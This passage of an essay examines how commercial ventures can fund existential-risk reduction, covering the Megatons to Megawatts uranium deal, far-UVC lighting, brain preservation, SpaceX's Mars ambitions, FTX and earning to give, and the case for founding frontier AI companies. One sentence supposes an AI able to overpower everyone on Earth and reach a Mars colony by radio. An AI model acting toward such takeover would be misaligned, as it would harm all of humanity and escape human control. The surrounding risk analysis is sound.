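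The deal's effect on the world's safety is harder to judge. Hughes (2025), an American official who worked on the deal, writes in the history *Megatons Into Megawatts* that it eliminated a third of the world's bomb material. But when nationalists in the Russian parliament attacked the deal in 1999, Rybachenkov defended it by pointing out that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of weapons uranium. Russia's ability to fight a nuclear war hardly changed, which made the deal acceptable in Moscow but limited its value against the worst catastrophe.

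The main safety benefit was a lower risk that uranium or expertise would reach terrorists or other governments. Hughes said in MIT Technology Review's *A Farewell to Arms* that in the early years the proceeds "basically were the budget" of Russia's atomic ministry. But the American Physical Society's *Liquidating the Cold War* warned in 1998 that money that kept weapons scientists at home could also pay for new weapons. Nobody has established what would have happened to the uranium without the programme. A Columbia University network is still testing rival explanations of the programme, and CNDSI's *Evaluating Megatons to Megawatts* (2026) schedules its seminar on outcomes for June 2027.

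### A buyer with a reason to stop buying

The American buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government company that also ran the country's two enrichment plants and that the government planned to sell to private investors. Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, saw early on that USEC had the wrong incentives. With government subsidies, USEC could produce a standard unit of enrichment work for about $60, but the United States had agreed to pay Russia $82. Because total demand was flat, each Russian unit replaced one of USEC's own and reduced the company's profit by about $22.

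The 500 tonnes contained about 90 million units, so on these figures USEC stood to lose about $2 billion over the life of the deal. Like design A, its own production offered more profit and less safety. Buying from Russia also meant funding a competitor and leaving more of its own plants idle.

USEC bought no weapons uranium in 1994, and by the end of 1996 it was due to have bought only about half the planned amount. In July 1996, Russia offered to supply fuel made from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium the following year. According to Neff's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* (Arms Control Association, 1998), USEC agreed to take 12 tonnes and asked the government to approve that amount without mentioning the larger offer. After the government intervened, USEC took 13.4 tonnes.

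While the government owned USEC, it could tell the company to accept lower profits. It gave up that power when it sold USEC in July 1998. Officials had also raised the company's value by giving it large stocks of government uranium, which USEC planned to sell within a few years. Analysts cut their forecasts of uranium prices by up to 40%. This hurt Russia, because USEC paid only for the enrichment and left Russia to find other buyers for the natural uranium that the fuel replaced. Three Western companies that had provisionally agreed to buy it now wanted different terms. On 2 September, President Boris Yeltsin told Bill Clinton that he was about to end the deal. Neff estimated that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the deal ended.

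Clinton talked Yeltsin out of it, and Congress provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. Deliveries still stopped for more than six months, until a new agreement allowed them to restart in August 1999. The $325 million helped save the project and was less than 3% of the $12 billion that the governments then expected the deal to be worth.

The next request for money was less justified. In late 1999, USEC threatened to resign as the American buyer unless it received $200 million, saying it was subsidising national security. Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (2001), calculated that until 2000 the company had been earning a profit of about $30 a unit on Russian fuel, because of old contracts with high prices and discounts inherited from the government. The government refused to pay and began interviewing possible replacements, and USEC backed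 down. The company had claimed that b was below c when b was above c, and the government avoided a needless subsidy because it could find another buyer.

Neff has a stake in his own idea, and his estimates are not entirely consistent. In 2001, he argued that USEC could produce enrichment for less than Russia's price only in small volumes, because replacing all the Russian fuel would require expensive electricity. That casts doubt on his earlier claim that USEC's profits would triple without the deal. But Falkenrath, who had no such stake, identified the same conflict before the sale. He blamed the officials who had put USEC in that position rather than the company, which was doing what any company would do there.

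The deal made money for the participants as a group, but USEC could do better by obstructing it. An advocate therefore has to compare b with c separately for everyone whose cooperation the project needs, because the total gain can hide a participant who has a reason to stop cooperating.

USEC kept buying until the programme ended in 2013, but went bankrupt despite repeated government bailouts, according to Senator Markey's office. Russia declined to extend the deal, saying it needed its remaining surplus for its own nuclear industry. It also had less reason to continue, because the United States had agreed to let it supply up to 20% of the American market with ordinary uranium products from 2014, so it could earn money there without giving up any weapons material.

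### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaner indoor air could prevent ordinary colds and flu, and it might also slow an engineered pandemic. Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air, while ultraviolet light disables them. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers have to shield people from the beam. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and barely penetrates living tissue, so it can shine directly into an occupied room within exposure limits. The lamps can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, which makes them attractive against a new one.

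In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) used far-ultraviolet light to reduce the level of live airborne bacteria by about 98% while continuing to release more. But building owners want to know how many illnesses the lamps prevent, and the evidence on that for ultraviolet light in general is weaker. In a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet devices in Australian aged-care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found no clear effect on their main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis found a modest reduction. People also catch infections at close range and in rooms without devices.

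Suppose an office has 100 workers, each of whom misses five days a year with respiratory infections, and each missed day costs the employer $300, for a total of $150,000 a year. If a third of the infections spread in the office and cleaner air prevents half of those, the employer saves $25,000 a year. If cleaner air prevents only a tenth of them, the employer saves $5,000. An air-cleaning system could easily be worth buying to save $25,000 a year but not to save $5,000, so uncertainty about the effect can be enough to stop a purchase. The landlord may also have to pay for the equipment, while the tenant gets the savings.

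An advocate could contribute more by funding good trials than by buying lamps, because a successful trial would help every manufacturer and so no single manufacturer has much reason to pay for it. If the results were good, many buildings might install the equipment without a subsidy, and if not, advocates would at least avoid spending more on it.

Even then, owners would probably buy a system too weak for a pandemic. A fairly weak system can prevent ordinary colds, but a pandemic requires spare capacity that earns nothing in a normal year. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, addressed this in 2023 with Standard 241, which specifies how much clean air a building should provide when its operators switch it to a mode for high infection risk. The standard is voluntary unless a government or client requires it. An owner who follows it pays for the extra capacity,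 while much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building.

### Brain preservation and longer lives

The most personal return is one's own survival. A person who expects to be alive in 2200 has a much stronger selfish interest in that year than one who expects to die within forty years. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, a selfish person discounts the future for both extinction and her own death. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and a yearly personal death risk of 1%, she gives a benefit a hundred years away about 33% of its full weight. If her own risk falls to 0.1%, the weight rises to about 82%.

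Longer lives would therefore make people more patient, but they wouldn't solve the free-rider problem. Long-lived voters might support more government spending on safety, though, since everyone else would have to pay too. But dictators might also live longer, and a dictatorship that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe.

People also have a selfish reason to hurry the development of advanced AI, since those who die during a delay would miss any extra years of life it could give them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers people who have about 40 years left to live. In his simplest case, a safe superintelligence would extend that to about 1,400 years, and an unsafe one would kill everybody. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about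 97%. Bostrom explores this reasoning without endorsing it as a policy.

Advocates of brain preservation want to remove that reason. The procedure uses chemicals and cold to preserve the structure of a dying person's brain, in the hope that later technology can revive them. If people who die during a delay still have a chance of revival, they lose less from it. The technology for revival doesn't exist, so estimates of whether this could work are guesses. In surveys by researchers who favour the idea, neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that revival could ever be possible.

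If a preserved person has a 25% chance of being revived and living 1,400 more years, life expectancy without AI rises from 40 years to 390, and the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 72%. That is still a very high risk to accept. The chance of revival would have to be about 87% to bring the acceptable risk down to 10%.

The argument looks better when the choice is between building AI now and building it later. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, and a person has an 80% chance of surviving those ten years. If she cares only about reaching the long life that safe AI would bring, her chance is 80% without the delay and 76% with it, so she prefers not to wait. Preservation with a 25% chance of revival raises her chance with the delay to about 81%, so she then prefers to wait.

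A seriously ill person with a 50% chance of surviving the delay would still want to hurry, because preservation raises his chance only from 48% to 59%. So at these odds, preservation changes the minds of people who were already nearly indifferent, but not of those with the most to lose from waiting. It may influence the people who run AI companies even less. Most are middle-aged, and one advocate of preservation concedes that they are more likely to be motivated by money and power than by fear of death.

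People who sign up for preservation also mostly do it for themselves, and one more customer has almost no effect on society's attitude to risk. If a tenth of Americans had to sign up before politics changed, a single customer would bring the country about one thirty-millionth of the way there. An advocate would do better to fund research that makes the procedure cheaper and tests whether memories survive it, but would still have to compare that with funding work on existential risk directly.

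In Jones's model, the hope that AI will extend lives makes selfish people more willing to risk extinction. People who already had long lives, or trusted preservation, would have less to gain from that risk and more to lose. Medical progress would therefore encourage caution about AI only if it came before advanced AI and people believed it would work.

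## Businesses built to pay for a long-term goal

The owners in the last section did only what was profitable for them, so an advocate had to look for projects that already earned back most of their cost. Someone who owns a profitable business can spend the profit on a goal that earns nothing. Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and wants it to settle Mars, so the company sells technology that he also needs for his goal. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and planned to give most of his profit away. An exchange does nothing for humanity's survival, so his plan depended entirely on the donations.

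### Rockets, satellites and Mars

DW reports that Musk's ultimate goal is to create self-sustaining cities on Mars. A settlement insures humanity against extinction only if it could survive without ships from Earth. SpaceX is open with potential investors about wanting to prevent extinction. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, SpaceX argues that living on a single planet exposes humanity to threats it can't control, and adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

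SpaceX's customers pay for launches and internet access rather than a Mars settlement, but all three need cheap rockets. Governments and companies buy the launches. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger US national security missions and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. Households buy internet access from Starlink, a network of about 9,600 satellites with 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. According to a NASA estimate that SpaceX cites, the first Falcon 9 rocket cut the cost of reaching orbit to about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010, from a historical average of $18,500. SpaceX hopes Starship, a much larger rocket it is still testing, will bring the cost below $200.

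The company's figures for 2025 show where the money came from and where it went:

| Part of the business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | −$2.6 billion | $20.7 billion |

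The launch business lost money only because it spent $3 billion developing Starship, and would otherwise have made about $2.3 billion. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* reports that in 2025 Musk thanked Starlink customers for helping to pay for Mars. The accounts support this, since Starlink's operating profit was larger than Starship's development cost. The AI losses come from xAI, another of Musk's companies, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. SpaceX then added xAI's earlier results to its own.

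Starlink's customers, though, support only transport. A settlement also has to grow food, recycle air and water, make medicines and spare parts, and raise healthy children in about a third of Earth's gravity. Few customers on Earth need any of that. SpaceX's prospectus lists passenger and cargo transport to Mars, and manufacturing and energy production there, among the industries that "do not exist today". The amount of transport needed is also enormous. In May 2025, Musk planned to send 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each able to carry 300 tons. That is about 150,000 tons in one year, roughly twenty times everything SpaceX had put into orbit by March 2026.

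Commercial income can pay for the rocket, but money for the settlement would have to come from profits that shareholders might want for themselves.

### From private company to public shareholders

SpaceX once treated staying private as a way to protect the goal. In 2018 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it couldn't go public until it was flying regularly to Mars. By December 2025 the company was preparing to sell shares, though it had not yet sent a Starship to Mars. It wanted the money mainly for data centres in orbit, where solar power is nearly constant. CNA's *SpaceX IPO filing brings Musk's interplanetary ambitions to Wall Street* put the planned sale at $75 billion and the company's value at about $1.75 trillion. On the eve of the listing, NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow* linked to a report that investors had asked to buy $250 billion of shares.

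SpaceX also changed its destination. Musk had promised to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. Work on a Mars city would start in five to seven years. In The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon*, he says that the "overriding priority" is securing civilization's future and that the Moon is faster. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, but for Mars only every 26 months.

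The Space Review points out that the planets have always moved like that, and suggests that the change of plan is due to demand for AI computing. Musk now wants to build AI satellites in factories on the Moon and send them into space with an electromagnetic launcher. Robert Zubrin, a prominent campaigner for settling Mars, called the new plan a huge mistake, partly because he thinks the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. If he is right, a Moon city would be quicker to build but useless as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, because it could not survive without supply ships.

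The change could be a detour that speeds up the original plan, as Musk has suggested, or an early case of mission drift, in which the goal that brings in an organisation's income gradually replaces its original one. SpaceX does have incentives to drift. In May 2026, it agreed to rent computing capacity to the AI company Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. This would bring in $15 billion a year, more than Starlink's revenue in 2025, although either side can cancel at 90 days' notice after the first three months. In the first quarter of 2026, about three quarters of SpaceX's capital spending went on AI.

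### What SpaceX owes its shareholders, and Mars

In December 2025, SpaceX's finance chief said that money from the share sale would help pay for a Moon base and missions to Mars. The prospectus lists four uses for the money: AI computing, launch sites and rockets, more satellites, and general corporate purposes. The rockets include Starship, so the two statements are compatible. But the list does not oblige SpaceX to spend any of the money on Mars itself, and the company reserves the right to change its plans.

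The strongest link to Mars is Musk's pay. He receives a billion shares if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Fortune (2026) reports that the award comes in 15 parts and that Musk gets all of it only if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion. Based on the share count in the prospectus, the billion shares would then be worth well over $500 billion.

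This incentive is weaker than it sounds. Musk has to be working at SpaceX when the board certifies the colony, and he was 54 when the company filed the prospectus. If a city of a million takes forty years, he would be in his nineties. SpaceX also doesn't mention self-sufficiency when it describes the condition. A million people who depended on monthly deliveries of medicine from Earth could earn Musk his shares and offer humanity no protection. He can already vote the shares, which carry ten votes each and make up about 16% of all votes before the new investors are counted.

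Some investors worry that SpaceX will spend too much on Mars. In City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, finance professor Jay Ritter says that even if Starlink makes tens of billions of dollars a year, the company may squander the money on sending people to Mars. Shareholders could do little about it. Musk controls 85% of the votes, according to Mint's *SpaceX’s IPO is a bet gravity doesn’t apply to Elon Musk*. Anyone who wants to sue the directors on the company's behalf needs 3% of the shares, which would cost over $50 billion at the planned valuation. Texas law also presumes that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest, so a shareholder has to overcome that presumption and prove something as serious as fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

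Musk is free to choose whether SpaceX spends its profits on Mars. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn that he could take business opportunities away from the company, sell himself its assets cheaply, or sell most of his shares and still keep control. They wrote for investors who care about returns, but the warning also applies to anyone who buys shares to help settle Mars. If Musk dies, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts. SpaceX hasn't disclosed who they are, and nobody knows whether they care about preventing extinction.

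### Would a settlement on Mars reduce the risk?

Even if SpaceX stays committed to its goal, a settlement would help only if it protects against the catastrophes most likely to happen. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is a poor example of these. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future in the next century at about one in a million, compared with 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI.

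A Mars settlement would offer little protection against the largest of these risks, an AI that could overpower everyone on Earth. Such an AI could reach Mars by radio within minutes, and the settlers would depend on computers for breathable air. A settlement could more plausibly protect against pandemics, because the six-month journey would serve as a long quarantine. Most of its value this century would therefore come from protection against pandemics.

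Suppose the settlement becomes self-sufficient in 50 years and from then on would save humanity in half of the pandemics that would otherwise end its future. If the 3% risk is spread evenly over the century, half of it remains after 50 years, so the settlement lowers the century's risk by 0.75 percentage points. That would be a great achievement, but a refuge on Earth could do as much good if it were ready in ten years, when 2.7 of the 3 percentage points remain, and worked in only 28% of cases.

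Refuges on Earth should also be much cheaper than a Mars settlement. Even after an asteroid impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity, and survivors could eventually walk outside. A shelter underground or on a remote island needs stores, filters and a trained crew, while a Mars settlement needs all of that plus a complete industrial economy. If moving and housing each settler cost $1 million more than the settler could pay, a city of a million would need a subsidy of $1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's proposed refuge budget of $1.65 billion a year would take about 600 years to reach that total.

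The comparison slightly understates the case for Mars, because the money isn't interchangeable. People will pay for satellite internet, and some will pay to live on another planet, but almost nobody wants to spend years in a bunker. A refuge also works only if people are inside when the pathogen starts to spread, whereas settlers would live on Mars all the time for their own reasons. A settlement could also protect humanity for centuries. These are good reasons to welcome one if commercial demand pays for most of it, but an advocate spending her own money to reduce risk this century should still fund the refuge first.

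SpaceX also works on AI. If building advanced AI raises the risk from AI by even one percentage point, that increase outweighs the whole benefit of the settlement in the example above. Musk would reply that xAI makes the technology safer, which is the same reason other AI companies give for joining the industry.

### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking highly paid work, or founding a business, to donate the proceeds to whatever seems most useful. A donor can switch from funding Mars rockets to funding refuges if refuges turn out to be better, which a company that builds the rockets can't easily do.

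Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, argued in 2006 that activists should consider making lots of money. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument on LessWrong, an online forum he had just founded. He wrote that a lawyer who wants to help a soup kitchen does more good by working an extra hour and paying someone to serve than by serving himself. Readers who worried about AI could apply this to the Singularity Institute, the small research group Yudkowsky had helped start. Few had the skills to do its research, but many could earn a good salary and pay someone who did.

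The argument depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a woman takes a job at a trading firm for $300,000 a year and gives away half. If she had turned the job down, the firm would have hired someone else, who would probably have donated little. Nearly all of her $150,000 is therefore extra money, enough to pay two researchers $75,000 each. If she had become a researcher instead, she might only have displaced the next-best applicant. But the money helps only if there are good people and projects to fund, and she has to keep wanting to give it away.

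Bankman-Fried followed this advice. As a physics student he met the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggested earning to give, and he went to work for the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, which bought Bitcoin where it was cheap and sold it in places such as Japan where it cost more. He started FTX two years later. When the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022 for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen called him perhaps the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away.

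Cowen asked Bankman-Fried where his next million would go. Bankman-Fried chose pandemic preparedness, and mentioned an organisation that lobbied Washington to spend more on it. His brother was heavily involved in that organisation. Bankman-Fried thought he saw ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively. He also thought that people who could start and run new projects were scarcer than money.

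### The Future Fund and the collapse of FTX

In February 2022, Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments, a large increase for a field with few large donors. These included $10 million for HelixNano, a company developing vaccines, and $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. To find projects quickly, the fund gave more than a hundred outside people their own grant budgets.

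The money came from a business that was secretly using its customers' deposits. Customers deposited dollars and cryptocurrency with FTX to trade, and FTX let Alameda borrow from these deposits almost without limit. Alameda put much of the money into investments that it couldn't sell quickly. When cryptocurrency prices fell in mid-2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, and Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money.

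On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that many of Alameda's assets were FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its large holding of FTT. The token's price collapsed, and customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars that FTX didn't have. FTX stopped paying them on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

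The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that many grants would probably go unpaid. Some people had already left jobs or hired staff, relying on the promised money. Recipients who had already been paid could still lose the money, because bankruptcy administrators can reclaim gifts a company made while insolvent. Effective Ventures, a group of charities closely linked to MacAskill, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which studied AI safety, gave back its $1.25 million grant.

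Most customers eventually did better than expected. Under the plan a court approved in October 2024, 98% of them were due about 119% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. But the market was near its bottom that day, so a customer who had owned one bitcoin could expect about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

### Should a donor care about risk?

Bankman-Fried thought altruists should take more financial risk than other people. Most people avoid large gambles because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. But a cause such as global health is so large that one more million does almost as much good as the previous one, so a small donor should choose whatever gives the largest donation on average. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried said that people who try to help the world would end up overrepresented among the most successful, and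 maybe also among the least successful.

The theory is right about small donors. A donor might have to choose between giving $1 billion for certain and taking a 10% chance of giving $15 billion, which is worth $1.5 billion on average. If every doubling of a cause's total funds does the same amount of good, and the cause already has W billion dollars, then a gift of x billion is worth log₂(1 + x/W) doublings. The better choice therefore depends on W.

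| What the cause already has | $1 billion for certain | 10% chance of $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.00 doublings | 0.40 doublings |
| $10 billion | 0.138 doublings | 0.132 doublings |
| $100 billion | 0.014 doublings | 0.020 doublings |

The gamble is clearly better only when the cause has much more money than the donor. Bankman-Fried's fortune exceeded $20 billion at its peak, and existential risk reduction had only a few other large donors, so he belonged near the top of the table. If a thousand small donors take independent gambles, some of them win and the cause gets its money. A loss by one donor who holds a large share of the money reduces funding for the whole field.

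In the interview, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a more extreme version, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact, because humanity might have settled the second one anyway, but he was willing to accept the hypothetical. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that he might also gamble it into "an enormously valuable existence".

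The arithmetic is the same for money. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the stake. The chance of winning all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. A player who wins them all has 1,024 times the stake, and everyone else has nothing. After a hundred rounds, the expected value is about seven times the stake, and the chance of having anything left is less than 1 in 10²⁹.

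Someone who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop, because the next round always has an expected gain of another 2%. If the game never ends, she is certain to lose everything, even though every decision looked good.

A more cautious player with the same odds can stake only 2% of her money each round, so she can't lose it all. The Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises long-run growth, recommends this fraction. After 1,000 rounds, her typical result is also about 1.22 times what she started with. She needs a hundred times as many rounds, but she will probably end up ahead.

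None of this refutes someone who thinks that 1,024 Earths are 1,024 times as good as one, because her average outcome is better if she stakes everything. But the assumption is false for money, since a cause can't use the thousandth billion as well as the first. It is also a very strange position for someone who wants to prevent extinction, because ten rounds of Cowen's game would cause extinction 99.88% of the time.

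Real gambles can also lose more than the stake. The player in the example bets her own money and at worst ends up with nothing, but Bankman-Fried bet his customers' savings without asking them. When he lost, charities had to pay back grants, and people who had praised him lost credibility. A donor who treats such a loss as no worse than ending up with nothing will take risks that are bad even on average.

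Going bankrupt also means missing later gains. Bankman-Fried's companies had put $500 million into Anthropic, and the bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. By February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the stake would probably have been worth well over $10 billion, even after dilution by later investors. He had taken so much risk elsewhere that he was no longer in business to collect that gain, so it doesn't prove that his gambles were good ones.

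It is hard to say whether the theory led to the fraud. According to a courtroom report, Kaplan described Bankman-Fried at the sentencing as willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces that report next to the exchange from the interview. MacAskill has since drawn on the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who studied white-collar criminals and found that they seldom weigh costs and benefits. Both explanations could be partly right, because a man who is used to thinking of caution as a mistake may act recklessly without stopping to calculate.

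### The AI fortunes

The next very large donations for existential risk are likely to come from people who build AI. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation announced that it would first spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

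A founder who owned 2% of a company worth $380 billion would have $7.6 billion, and 80% of that is about $6 billion. Seven such founders would give about $43 billion, more than 300 times what the Future Fund had committed by June 2022. But a pledge to give away wealth doesn't commit a founder to spending it on existential risk, and some of it will surely go to global health and other causes. Founders can also change their minds or delay giving, but staff who have already moved shares into a charitable fund can't take them back.

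The lesson about large donors applies to this group more than it did to Bankman-Fried. Most of their wealth is in the shares of a few companies in one industry, so a crash would hit all of them at the same time. If AI shares provided 60% of the money for AI safety and lost three quarters of their value, the field would suddenly lose 45% of its income. Donors who provide that much of a field's funding should want to sell some shares early, even if the price later looks too low.

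One good argument for keeping the shares is that they will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work will be most urgent. But research takes years, and money that arrives after companies have released the most dangerous systems may be too late to help. A founder who sells a tenth of her shares every year gives up part of the gain but lets researchers start work now.

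## Joining a dangerous industry in order to steer it

Several founders of the companies behind these fortunes began building advanced AI partly because they feared it could kill everyone. Unlike Megatons to Megawatts, which turned something dangerous into a useful product, an AI company sells the dangerous thing itself, so it can easily add more risk than it removes.

The argument for starting one anyway goes like this:

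1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever careful people do.
2. The companies with the best models set the industry's norms, hire the best researchers and get a hearing from governments.
3. A company needs a lot of revenue to have the best models.
4. People who take the risk seriously should therefore start or join such a company and compete.

### What has to be true

Even if somebody will build advanced AI anyway, the timing matters. If the careful company's participation means that advanced AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2040, the world has five fewer years to prepare.

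Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would replace the investment and much of the talent. He thinks many competitors don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to go slowly and goes fast only because the others do. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

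If competitors won't copy a careful company out of concern for safety, the company has to influence them through other things they want, such as good recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he tries to do this at Anthropic. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the overall strategy a "race to the top" and sees similar pressure from customers and the media.

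This pressure can only spread measures that are fairly cheap. Suppose a rival loses ten engineers a year because it lacks some practice, and each engineer is worth $3 million to it. The rival will pay up to $30 million a year to match the practice. It won't hold back a model for three months if the model would earn $500 million a month. Expensive measures need a law or an agreement, and Karnofsky himself sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

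The company makes the world safer only if its influence lowers the risk by more than the lost preparation time raises it. If its influence lowers the risk by i percentage points, it brings advanced AI forward by t years, and each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk by d points, then i must be greater than t × d. Assume that the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, and that a year of preparation lowers it by one point. A company that brings AI forward by six months then has to use its influence to cut the risk to below 9.5%, and one that brings it forward by two years has to cut it to below 8%.

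Nobody knows these numbers, and an extra year is probably worth more at some times than at others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, with much more capable models to study, could greatly reduce the risk.

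If so, the harm depends on how a company speeds things up. Suppose it makes both the first useful models and the first dangerous ones arrive a year early. Governments have a year less to prepare, but researchers still have just as long to study the useful models before the dangerous ones arrive. A company that drives up the whole industry's spending every year does more damage, because it shortens the time researchers have.

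### The founders' reasons

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind's founders made the argument less explicitly than their successors, but they acted on something like it when Google bought the company in 2014. Google supplied money and computing power, and the founders reportedly obtained a promise that it would set up an ethics board for AI.

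Google's lead then became a reason to start a competitor. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified that Google had had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He said Google's co-founder Larry Page had not seemed concerned enough about safety. Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI, according to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026). Musk wanted a nonprofit as a counterpoint to Google.

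Sam Altman stated the argument most plainly in a 2015 email to Musk that litigation later made public. He wrote that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a structure in which the technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded, as Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*.

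OpenAI's leaders soon decided that donations wouldn't keep them at the forefront of AI. In their 2018 charter, they wrote that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to influence AI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. That December, Musk, who had left the board, warned them by email that they needed billions of dollars a year to matter next to Google. In 2019 they created a for-profit arm, which OpenAI says was meant to buy computing power and pay top scientists (The Citizen, *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk sued over the change, and a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

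Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In his account, the risk from building AI depends on the builders' choices, and people are wrong to treat it as fixed. He believed that a company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt, using responsible practices to attract talent, and telling the public what it learned about the risks. Comparing the risk with and without the company is the right test, though Amodei was writing in November 2026, when he had a very large company to defend.

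Musk founded xAI in 2023. Jacobs reports that he testified he had put off starting an AI company until then because he feared doing more harm than good. The judge pointed out to the lawyers that, despite the risks he described, Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space".

People who worried about Google founded OpenAI, people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's founders started xAI. Each new company gave the others one more competitor. A founder who considers only her own company can easily miss this, because anyone who trusts themselves more than the people already in the industry can make the same argument for starting one.

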